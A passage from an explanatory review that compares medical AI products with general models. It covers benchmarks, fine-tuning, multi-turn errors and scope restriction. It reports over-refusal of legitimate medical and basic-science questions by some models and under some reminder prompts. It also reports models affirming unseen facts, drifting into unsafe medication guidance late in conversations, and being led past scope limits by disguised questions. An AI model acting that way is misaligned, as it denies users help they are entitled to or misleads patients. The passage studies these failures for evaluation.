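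OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that raters called "much better", so many of its wins were narrow. This kind of comparison also cannot show whether the losing answer was wrong, or whether either answer was dangerous.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. These steps do not remove the problem of where the questions came from, which is the NYU problem in reverse. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. The raters without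 accounts also preferred its answers, by 22.6 points for accuracy, so customer loyalty cannot explain the whole result.

Differences in the questions probably explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Oermann told Palmer that his colleagues at NYU tended to ask GPT short questions, and that the questions in the OpenEvidence set were far longer. But length may not be the important difference, because none of the 20 randomly sampled questions that Feng and colleagues print is longer than one sentence.

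There must be other causes, because Feng and colleagues also tested the systems on 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the sets on which OpenEvidence had lost at NYU, and this time it won by 14.1 points for accuracy. Physicians compared pairs of answers in this test, whereas at NYU language models had marked each answer against fixed criteria. OpenEvidence also now answered through an API, in a version from June 2026, and two of its three opponents were newer. The use of language models as markers is unlikely to fully explain the different results, because when Feng and colleagues had general models judge the same pairs as the physicians, those models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, though they ranked the other systems differently.

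A third group measured harm directly. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark built from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Harm includes both recommending something dangerous and leaving out something necessary. A "do nothing" option lets researchers see how much harm inaction would cause. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,100 tasks with 12,747 expert annotations across ten specialties.

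The benchmark's developers published new results in July 2026, this time with API access to clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that these tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The comparison included current general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Doximity's assistant ranked first, but the differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

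This is the strongest result in favour of specialised products, and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But companies chose whether to take part, and UpToDate did not take part. Before the July tests, the researchers had also tested major clinical tools by hand on 100 of the benchmark's questions, told the companies their results, and then published sample cases and the marking scheme. A company could have used this information to improve its product for the benchmark. Palmer's account contains no sign that any did, and developers of general models could also read the published material.

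More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools may have done better because their developers design them to work through guidelines, which list the steps a doctor should not forget. That explanation doesn't fit well with the NYU study, in which OpenEvidence attracted more comments about missing safety information than any other system. Both results can be right, because a long consultation and a short question to GPT call for different amounts of detail. For a buyer, a test on questions from its own clinicians is therefore a better guide than any published ranking.

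### What medical training does to a general model

Comparing products doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, since a vendor can also improve retrieval, instructions and layout. A cleaner comparison is to train a copy of a general model further on medicine and give both models the same test. Developers hope for gains on medical questions, but they may overlook losses in other abilities if they test only medicine.

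*Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports that a base model's score on a test of instruction-following, the ability to obey explicit directions in a prompt, fell from 64.70 to 41.04 after medical training. The model lost more than a third of its original score in an ability that isn't specific to medicine.

Developers often rely on written instructions to confine a model to one task. If medical training makes the model less likely to follow instructions, it also weakens those restrictions. In the medication-reminder example, the developer might instruct the assistant never to give a dose time when a message mentions a change in the patient. A fine-tuned model could know sedatives well and still ignore that rule.

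Medical training can also weaken safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety, tested Qwen3, a family of general models, alongside medical versions.

| Model size | General version's safety score | Medical version's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32B | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The medical version scored lower on safety than the general version at both sizes, by 1.10 points at 8B and 1.55 points at 32B. The 32B medical model also scored below the 8B general model.

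Both losses probably occur because fine-tuning changes the parameters that store the model's earlier abilities. Near the end of a general model's training, developers usually teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If they then train it on thousands of medical questions, each followed by a direct answer, the model practises answering but not declining. It may learn more medicine but become less likely to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

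Medical training does not always cause these losses. In a study of language models for controlling a robotic health attendant, UltraMedical, a medically trained model, showed a gain in safety, though this is only one case. The behaviour that training examples teach probably matters more than their subject. Examples that include refusals, warnings and questions back to the patient could preserve those habits, and developers can check whether they do by repeating the general model's safety and instruction tests after each round of training.

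Training on medical text can help where the original model is weak. Continued training on German medical text improved the performance of 7B models on German medical tasks. Small models can hold only limited knowledge, and German medical writing probably makes up little of their original training text. A much larger model has less to gain because it has probably learned more of this material already. Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller, purpose-built ones once they are large and complex enough to take in material from specialist fields. Stronger general models also tend to lose less accuracy when a question implies an important fact without stating it.

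Medical training appears most useful when a developer needs a small model, or works in a language or specialty that general models cover poorly. The case for it is weaker for English questions from clinicians. Feng and colleagues attributed OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, which may involve much more than training, so its results don't establish that medical training helps.

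### Cost, privacy and checking the answer

A buyer may prefer a specialised system even if it answers no better, possibly because it costs less, though that depends on the product. The prices that the NYU researchers collected in February 2026 are hard to compare. OpenEvidence was free to verified US clinicians and earned money from advertising. An individual subscription that included UpToDate Expert AI cost about $699 a year. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $14 per million output tokens. At those rates, $699 would pay for roughly 44,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each way, at about 1.6 cents each. The real number would be lower, because this estimate leaves out searches and the extra text a model generates while working out an answer. The buyer of a general model also needs someone to build and maintain the software around it.

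The case for small specialised models is stronger on cost. A 7B model needs far less computing power per answer than a frontier model, so an organisation with many simple, similar requests may save money by training one. The saving is greatest for tasks such as sorting letters by department, where nobody needs to converse with the system.

A small model, whether medical or general, can also protect privacy, because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' data inside the hospital. This protection depends on where the model runs, and medical training adds nothing to it. A specialised product that runs on its vendor's servers still sends questions outside the hospital. NYU Langone took another route, using a private version of GPT set up to comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records.

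Clinical products have their clearest advantage in auditability, which is how easily someone can check an answer and its basis. When Feng and colleagues displayed citations with the answers, OpenEvidence's win difference was 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for ease of checking. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician, told Spichak that he got better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, partly because it supplies references for its claims.

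In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed no cases of invented references, although three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the claims attached to them, which requires reading the papers. A specialist can do this quickly, but someone without medical training probably can't.

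Another check is PeerCheck, a process in which Doximity has physicians compare its assistant's output with the sources. Fortune writes that physicians review every answer, while Palmer writes that they review only a subset. The difference matters to a doctor, who needs to know whether anyone has checked the answer they are reading.

A developer can add citations, human review, retrieval from chosen guidelines and a layout designed for busy doctors without retraining the model. These additions can give a product many of the benefits of specialisation while leaving the model's language and general knowledge intact. Medical training is riskier because it can add knowledge but make the model worse at following instructions or less likely to refuse when it should.

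The product comparisons cannot show which approach handles open-ended dialogue better. The NYU researchers kept only single-message prompts from HealthBench, and Feng and colleagues excluded questions asked partway through a conversation. The two studies' real-world questions, 100 at NYU and 620 from OpenEvidence, also came from clinicians, who usually know which facts to include in a medical question.

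## Experiments on unstated context and long conversations

The product comparisons used questions that clinicians had written to stand alone. To measure how much leaving out context worsens the answers, researchers can ask each question twice, once as someone would say it and once with the missing context included.

### A doctor's shorthand

Du and colleagues made this comparison with PhysAssistBench, their benchmark for assistants that work alongside a doctor. It has 324 sessions of four turns each, based on real patient records from a Boston hospital. The assistant can search the patient's record, enter orders in it, or question a simulated patient whose replies the researchers fixed in advance. Language models wrote the doctor's requests, and a physician and eight trained annotators reviewed them. Another language model judged which marking criteria each answer met, and the score is the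 percentage met.

The examples below concern creatinine and eGFR, two measures of kidney function, and metformin, a diabetes drug that may be unsafe when the kidneys work poorly.

| What the doctor drops | Example | What it stands for | Average change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of something already mentioned | "Is it consistent with Stage 3 CKD?" | Whether the creatinine result fits stage 3 chronic kidney disease | −2.8 |
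| Everything except the new item | "eGFR?" | A request for the latest eGFR, straight after one for creatinine | −2.2 |
| The findings so far | "Given all of this, is it safe to continue the metformin?" | Whether metformin is safe with this creatinine and this eGFR | −5.3 |

A model has to find one earlier item to interpret "it". Interpreting "all of this" takes more work because the model must also identify which earlier findings are relevant to the question.

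Eight models answered both versions for each of the three kinds of shorthand, and the abbreviated version scored lower in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Du and colleagues single out GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as stronger systems that lost no more than 4 points on any kind. Among other leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6.4 when the doctor referred to all the findings so far. Smaller models had the largest losses. Qwen3.5-27B lost 9.8 points on pronouns, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 9.9 on phrases like "all of this".

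Broad ability therefore seems to help, but not consistently. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, never lost more than 3.1 points, while Claude and Gemini each had larger maximum losses. The experiment also can't test the prediction that everyday wording harms narrowly trained systems more, because Du and colleagues included no specialist medical models. They explain that many of these models are not public or don't work easily with the software for searching records. Everything the doctor dropped was still in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't measure how models handle facts that nobody has mentioned.

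Shorthand explained only a small part of the models' difficulty. Even with full wording, the eight models averaged only about 58 to 64. The gap was much larger in the main test, where the fourteen models scored 26.4 points lower on average when a turn required them to question the patient than when the record was enough. Those turns may have been harder in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to conversation. In one session that required questioning, the doctor asks whether metformin is still appropriate. The record contains an active prescription and a kidney result that gives no reason to stop. Only the patient can reveal that they stopped taking the drug weeks ago because of nausea and were too embarrassed to mention it.

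Shorthand may be riskier when the assistant can act. On turns that called for entering an order in the record, models averaged 55.6 when the doctor had dropped the verb, compared with 87.2 and 90.7 for the other two kinds of shorthand. Without a verb, "Metformin, 250 mg?" could be an instruction to prescribe the drug or a request to check the dose. The three scores come from different turns, so the comparison is rough.

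### Facts outside the conversation

In the wound-care study by Bali and colleagues, many of the missing facts had never been mentioned in the conversation. The researchers recruited 73 patients, with an average age of 72.5, who were having Mohs surgery for skin cancer. While waiting for a surgeon to close the real wound, the patients practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock wound on the face. They wore a smartwatch and talked to what sounded like a voice assistant, but a medically trained researcher chose the replies. Fifty-seven patients asked 171 questions in total. They resolved 11 themselves, leaving 160 that needed a response.

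Of those 160 questions, 67 (41.9%) depended on facts that the written procedure could not supply. Forty-five were about the physical state of something, such as whether a dressing was the right size. Another 21 were about the patient's surroundings, such as "Is this the tape?", and five depended on what the patient had already done (some questions needed more than one kind of fact). Some patients relied on the assistant to see for them much more than others did. When a patient asked a question that needed a visual judgement, their next question also needed one 60.0% of the time, compared with the 39.6% predicted from the steps of the procedure alone. So even a designer who knows the procedure perfectly can't predict how much a given patient will expect the assistant to see.

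The researchers then gave the 171 questions, as text, to seven general-purpose models. At first each model received only the conversation during the current step. They then added the full 14-step procedure, and finally a four-page handout on care after surgery that clinicians had checked. The mean error rate fell from 68% to 63% and then to 55%. Even with all this guidance, the best model made an error on 39% of the questions.

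Adding the procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to move ahead too soon, telling patients to start a later step before anything in the conversation showed that they had finished the current one. The procedure supplied the next step but no information about whether the patient was ready for it. When the researchers compared matched replies by hand, they found 35 cases where the model moved ahead only with the full procedure and seven where it did so only without it. For example, a patient at the sink asked, "Do I do it?" Without the full procedure, GPT-4o told the patient to wash their hands. With it, the model also described putting the bag of supplies on the clean counter.

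To test whether better instructions would reduce the errors, Bali and colleagues reran the test and explicitly told the models not to assume anything unseen, to offer a description or a question instead, and not to move on early. They kept three of the original models and added Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The instructions helped, but the mean error rate was still 47.5%, and the best combination of model and guidance failed on 28.1% of questions. None of these six was a flagship model of 2026, so the strongest current systems might do better.

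The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o marked the replies, and it matched the human consensus on whether a reply contained an error only about 84% of the time. The setting was also less demanding than caring for a real wound, since people practising on a mock wound in a clinic don't have to ask about bleeding, infection or pain.

### Why the replies went wrong

A wrong reply in the wound-care study could come from missing knowledge, missing perception, or a failure to recognise that something was missing. These causes need different remedies.

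Missing knowledge is the most familiar problem. A patient wasn't sure which side of the non-stick dressing should face the wound, and Claude Haiku 4.5 specified the shiny side. The expert said either side would do. Better documents can correct a mistake like that, and the handout did reduce errors, but incorrect guidance was still the most common error in six of the seven models that received it.

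No document can show what a patient is holding. A camera, which Bali and colleagues did not test, might show this, but it would sometimes be wrong about the scene and would create a new privacy problem in the home.

A model that cannot see what the patient sees can still reply correctly, however. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that it appeared to be, and did so again after the explicit warnings, although it could not see the packet. The experts who wrote the reference answers could not see it either, but they replied that the Vaseline comes in a labelled packet, which the patient could check. They gave descriptions like this in 36 of the 171 cases. In five others they gave a test the patient could apply, such as whether the dressing fully covers the wound. The model failed here because it did not recognise that the question was still open.

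A model can also express too much doubt. One patient had just cleaned the counter with spray and a paper towel and asked how the assistant knew that it was clean. GPT-4o replied that it didn't know and told the patient to wipe it down, although the conversation already contained the answer. A blanket instruction to doubt everything unseen could make such replies more common, and needless repetition is a burden for an older patient with one hand on a dressing.

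PhysAssistBench contains another sign that models don't always use what is available to them. Models from companies outside China did better in Chinese than in English on the same sessions. Of the turns that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in Chinese but failed in English, 23% involved too few searches of the record in English. Du and colleagues suspect that English training text contains many disclaimers that AI systems can't access medical records, and that these discourage the model from searching. They didn't test this explanation, but the model was able to make the searches.

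### When the facts arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used non-medical tasks to test whether models do as well when they get the facts over several messages as when they get them all in one.

One experiment used 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school arithmetic problems, and cut each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the cut-up version, a simulated user first asks only how long Jay will need to get ready, then adds one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and must then revise its answer.

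The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores were 39% lower when the model received the facts piece by piece than when it received the complete instruction. Models kept 95.1% of their performance with the complete instruction when they received all the pieces together as a bulleted list, so splitting up the text does not explain the drop. Bad luck on a single try is also hard to accept as an explanation, because on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer the model could try after every message, and the conversation ended as soon as it succeeded.

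Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, roughly how well the model does on a good run. They defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a model's best and worst conversations scored about 50 points apart. A developer who sees one test conversation go well has therefore learned little about how the next user's will go.

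Laban and colleagues attribute the problem partly to models answering too early. The models filled gaps with assumptions, produced a full solution, and then built on it even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones. The two reasoning models tested, which generate intermediate steps before they reply, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

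The simulated user released facts in small, regular doses, while real people usually say more at once. But when the researchers varied the number of pieces from two to eight for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even two pieces were enough to cause the effect. They also argue that their setup favored the models, because the simulated user eventually supplied every fact and never wandered off the subject.

Later work suggests that newer models still have the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), when users revised earlier details or changed what they wanted partway through, accuracy was up to roughly 30% lower than with a single message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had more trouble as the changes became more complex. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six mostly older models through eight rounds of changes to a program. Depending on the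 model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it.

Retrieving documents doesn't eliminate this problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts. Retrieval improved the answers, but with every retrieval method they were still worse when a question was split across several messages than when it came in one, and the strongest method had the largest absolute drop. One reason is that the fragments of a question produce different search terms from the whole question, so the software finds different documents. A medical assistant that depends on retrieval could therefore miss the right leaflet even if the patient has mentioned everything relevant.

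The medical evidence points in the same direction but is less tightly controlled. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's mean score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The later questions may have been harder, whereas Laban and colleagues compared the same task in both forms. GPT-5 stayed ahead of GPT-4o throughout, but its lead shrank from 17 points to about 9.

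Models also become less cautious as conversations get longer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models can usually keep a correct answer throughout a medical dialogue, but are much worse at continuing to withhold an answer when the user keeps suggesting wrong ones. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models using 500 synthetic scenarios and found that 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe reply later contained unsafe medication guidance.

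### False assumptions in the question

Sometimes a question is complete but rests on a mistake. Suppose a patient writes, "My cancer has spread, so surgery is out. How do I prepare for chemotherapy?" Surgery can still be an option for some cancers that have spread.

In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians scored answers to real questions from cancer patients. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13, compared with 3.20 for human social workers, but the physicians noticed that the models often failed to correct false assumptions in the questions. To test for this weakness, the researchers had one language model write questions around common myths, a second answer them, and a third check whether the answers addressed the myth. Specialists in blood and other cancers then verified the questions. Because the questions were designed to make models fail, they are useful for exposing failures but can't show how often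 these happen in practice.

*MedRedFlag* is closer to ordinary use. Its more than 1,100 questions come from a Reddit forum where members of the public consult clinicians, and in each case the clinician redirected the question instead of answering it as asked. The researchers measured separately whether a model's reply addressed the question's false assumption and whether it left out information that would reinforce it. A reply that warns that ice is bad for burns and then says how many minutes to apply it passes the first test but fails the second. Models often answered as if the assumption were true. Selection also limits this result, because the set contains only questions that needed redirecting. A model that challenged every question would do well on it but be very frustrating to use.

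False assumptions are hard for domain-specific systems to handle because they tend to make a question look more routine than it is. The chemotherapy question is a fluent medical question, so a filter would pass it and retrieval would find a good leaflet on preparing for chemotherapy.

### Asking before answering

Abbasian and colleagues built an intermediary that asks the user for missing facts before a general-purpose model answers. They note that prompting models to ask questions had not reliably improved results on MediQ, an earlier clinical benchmark, so they had a separate program choose the questions. That program uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that here connects symptoms to diagnoses, or foods to health conditions.

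The intermediary first finds every explanation in the graph that fits what the user has written and gives each one equal weight. It then looks for the yes-or-no question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty as Shannon entropy, H = −Σ b(h) log₂ b(h), where b(h) is the weight on explanation h. With eight equally weighted explanations, H is 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit. A question that separates one explanation from the other seven leaves about 2.46 bits on average, a gain of only 0.54. The intermediary asks the four-and-four question, deletes the explanations that conflict with the reply and repeats the process. Finally, it passes a clarified version of the query to the model.

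This procedure is efficient, but it doesn't account for how dangerous each explanation is. If one of eight possible explanations is a heart attack, a doctor would want to rule it out first, but the intermediary would start with the question that splits the list in half. Abbasian and colleagues say that the weights are not meant as clinical probabilities. A version for patients would presumably need to prioritize emergencies.

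They tested the method on 1,034 synthetic patients after hiding about half of each patient's symptoms. Five models named the exact diagnosis in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases when they answered directly or only rephrased the query, and in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with the intermediary. The gain was much smaller for the broad category of illness, where accuracy rose from between 74.7% and 83.8% to about 90%.

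The headline gain probably overstates the value of asking. The models that answered directly were right less often than the 29% they would have scored by always answering "viral sinusitis". Some of their failures may have been plausible diagnoses under names that didn't match the expected label. The intermediary also gave the models a shortlist of its remaining explanations, as well as more symptoms. With the intermediary, all five models included the right diagnosis among their top five answers in 90.6% to 90.9% of cases. Such close agreement between very different models suggests that the shortlist accounted for much of their accuracy. A fairer comparison would have included a model with the complete symptoms and no graph.

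The second test concerned diet. The researchers took 487 questions about whether someone could eat a particular food and removed the health condition that was supposed to decide the answer. Asking first improved accuracy for all five models, by between 0.8 and 10.5 percentage points. But the models had already scored 81% to 90% without the condition, so the food alone must often have given the answer away. The more worrying errors are unsafe foods that a model approved:

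| Model | Answered directly | Rephrased the question first | Asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 65 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 70 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 30 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 3 | 9 |

*Unsafe foods approved, out of 186.*

After clarification, Claude improved greatly, but Gemini approved five times as many unsafe foods as before. Gemini's overall accuracy still rose slightly because it also raised fewer false alarms. It was probably cautious when the person's condition was unstated and became less so once the condition was given. This trade-off is bad for someone with a food allergy, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show it.

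Asking questions spreads the facts over several turns, which is where Laban and colleagues found models going wrong. The intermediary avoids this problem by collecting the replies and giving the model a single clarified query. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four tasks when it received the facts piece by piece, 76.6 when the user also restated them all at the end of the conversation, and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message. If those results carry over to medicine, a developer should gather the facts and then start a new conversation that leaves out the model's earlier guesses.

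The intermediary can ask only about facts that somebody foresaw and included in the graph, and it relies on users to report them accurately. The simulated users in these tests answered reliably from the complete case. A real patient might misunderstand the question, forget a drug or give an uncertain answer, and people often can't judge things such as how dehydrated they are. Abbasian and colleagues suggest taking some of this information from medical records or wearable sensors, but they have not yet tested this.

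## Tests of whether a system keeps to its scope

A developer can't foresee every fact that a system might need to ask about, but can limit the damage by having the system decline requests it wasn't built to handle. Tests of scope measure how often the system declines these requests and how many legitimate ones it also turns away.

### How developers enforce scope

The easiest way to try to keep a system within its scope is to give it written instructions. A clinic can change these in minutes, but the model may not follow them. In wound-care tests by Bali and colleagues, many errors remained even with explicit warnings.

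A developer can also put a classifier in front of the model. The classifier gives each message a confidence score for every permitted kind of request, and the message counts as out of scope if its highest score is below a threshold set by the developer. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and a message's highest score is 0.55, for "book an appointment", the message is out of scope. A higher threshold catches more out-of-scope messages but also rejects more legitimate ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* investigates a variant that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a message to detect whether the message is out of scope.

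Some systems use fixed rules to screen messages. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics in low-resource settings that refuses questions about drug doses. Its screen blocks a message only if it contains both a request and a hazard, so a note that a patient has already had 500 mg of an antibiotic can pass.

A third method is to train the model itself to decline irrelevant requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compared several ways to do this across three model families. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the training examples included many kinds of irrelevant request. When the examples were too alike, a method called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, did quite well. Developers may often have too narrow a set of examples, since nobody can collect everything people might ask.

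These methods determine whether the system declines. When it does, many systems reply with a fixed fallback, a sentence written in advance. This keeps the system from inventing facts in the reply, but someone who reports chest pain gets the same sentence as someone who asks for a poem.

### Stray requests before large language models

Researchers were studying this problem before large language models became common. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the best-known test set. The set contains 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or changing the language setting, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same style, so a classifier could not separate them by tone.

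BERT, an early language model fine-tuned to sort requests into 150 intents, identified the correct intent for about 96% of in-scope requests, but no system recognised more than 66% of out-of-scope requests. BERT's detection rate rose from 40.3% to 59.2% when the number of out-of-scope training examples increased from 100 to 250. These examples take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to check each one against all 150 intents.

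Larson and colleagues cared more about missed out-of-scope requests than about false refusals. They argued that a missed request produces a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. That is reasonable for a banking assistant whose customer has time to rephrase. CLINC150 is still in use, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

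### Twenty-one assistants made from instructions

OffTopicEval, a benchmark by Lei and colleagues, tests written instructions, currently the easiest way for developers to keep a system to its scope. The team turned each of 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a medical appointment scheduler, a bank helper and a human resources helper. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions per language and two sets of out-of-scope questions. One set came directly from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other contained the same questions disguised as in-scope requests.

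The score combines the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, A, with the average refusal rate for the two out-of-scope sets, R:

Score = 2AR / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-scope questions and R, the average refusal rate for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two rates. An assistant that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32% of in-scope questions and refused 80.42% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 35.82% of the disguised ones. Its R is (80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12, and its score is 2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33.

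Assistants with similar scores can behave very differently. Mistral 24B scored 79.96 and Qwen-3 235B scored 77.77, but Mistral turned away more than a quarter of in-scope questions, while Qwen turned away fewer than 1%. A clinic that chose between them by score alone would pick Mistral, which would frustrate far more of its patients.

Lei and colleagues state that models missed 12.24% of plain out-of-scope questions on average. That figure roughly matches the average for only the larger model from each family; the average across all 12 models in their main English results was about 30%. Models did far worse when the questions were disguised.

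Leading commercial models of 2025 did much better, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 97.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.09 and GPT-5 89.04. Smaller models from the same companies were less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused only 7.9% of the plain out-of-scope questions. This weakness matters because a company running a simple booking assistant has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

The plain questions make the test easier in one respect, but also less realistic. Few people ask an appointment scheduler about abstract algebra. They are more likely to ask whether they can take ibuprofen before the appointment, which is much closer to the scheduler's subject. A good result on exam questions therefore doesn't show that an assistant will recognise the out-of-scope questions its own users ask.

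### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues also tried a change that needs no training, adding a short reminder after each user message to focus on the original instructions. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 70B improved from 53.9 to 95.0, while its acceptance of in-scope questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

The same reminder made other assistants worse. After the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every plain out-of-scope question, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.1% of in-scope questions in English. Mistral 24B improved in English, but its acceptance of in-scope questions in Hindi fell from 66.6% to 18.6%, a drop that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

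Longer instructions had mixed effects. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions when given only the first paragraph of its instructions, 85% when given six paragraphs, and 71% when given all eight. The researchers concluded that length had little influence on how models handled in-scope questions, but Mistral's acceptance of those questions fell from 90.6% to 71.7% as its instructions grew.

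Answering one out-of-scope question can also weaken the restriction for the rest of a conversation. In the human resources test, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions, but only 53.0% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral's and Gemma's refusal rates on the plain questions barely changed. A test that starts a new conversation for every question can't detect this weakness.

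### Newer models and uneven refusals

The 2026 results come from tests other than OffTopicEval, so they can't show how much newer models have improved on it. They do show that a model's ability still doesn't determine how well it keeps to its scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests security agents, AI systems that probe a client's computers for weaknesses and must leave certain targets alone. Models with very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to those limits. The benchmark also examines the steps an agent took, because an agent that fails to reach a forbidden target may still have tried.

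Adding software around a model can help keep it within its scope. *CareGuardAI* (2026) surrounds a patient-facing model with programs that sort the question, add instructions and check the draft reply. On 466 test prompts, safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8%, and compliance with required refusals rose from 82.4% to 98.9%. A system that declined every message would probably do well on both measures, so a buyer would also need to know how often CareGuardAI refuses questions it should answer.

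Refusal rates vary widely with the subject. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, which supports the concern that false refusals affect some groups more than others. Of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, which a psychiatric assistant would be built to answer.

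*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the items on five of eight benchmarks. On two of those five, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. On a set of rare disease cases, it refused nearly all those involving inborn metabolic disease but answered many more of those involving autoimmune disease in adults. Safeguards against biological misuse might explain some of this, but the researchers found no rule that accounted for the whole pattern.

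A domain-specific product is limited both by its own scope and by what the underlying model will answer. A developer can write perfect instructions for a metabolic disease assistant and still find that the model won't answer. The model's limits can also change when its maker releases a new version. Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of prompts that test the limits, with the right response to each, and rerunning it after every such change. The set also needs ordinary in-scope questions, or it will miss new false refusals.

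### What the two errors cost

Percentages don't show how many users each error affects, because that depends on how often people ask out-of-scope questions. Suppose a clinic's booking assistant receives 10,000 messages, 5% of them out of scope, and performs as GPT-OSS 120B did on in-scope and plain out-of-scope questions.

| Messages | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 in scope | 9,435 | 65 |
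| 500 out of scope | 98 | 402 |

The assistant wrongly answers 98 out-of-scope messages and wrongly refuses 65 in-scope ones. These counts are fairly close, even though the assistant is far more accurate on in-scope messages, because there are many more of them. If only 1% of messages were out of scope, it would wrongly answer about 20 and wrongly refuse about 67. The two errors are equally common when about 3.4% of messages are out of scope.

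A filter threshold that works well for one kind of out-of-scope message can work badly for another. Suppose the 500 out-of-scope messages are all emergencies, such as chest pain mentioned while booking. A clinic would see far fewer, but using the same number keeps the results comparable. If treating an emergency as a routine booking is 100 times as harmful as refusing a routine booking, then 98 missed emergencies and 65 refused bookings give a total harm of 98 × 100 + 65 = 9,865. A stricter filter that missed half as many emergencies but refused ten times as many routine bookings would reduce the total to 4,900 + 650 = 5,550. If the out-of-scope messages were instead questions about parking, where both errors matter equally, the same stricter filter would raise the total from 163 to 699.

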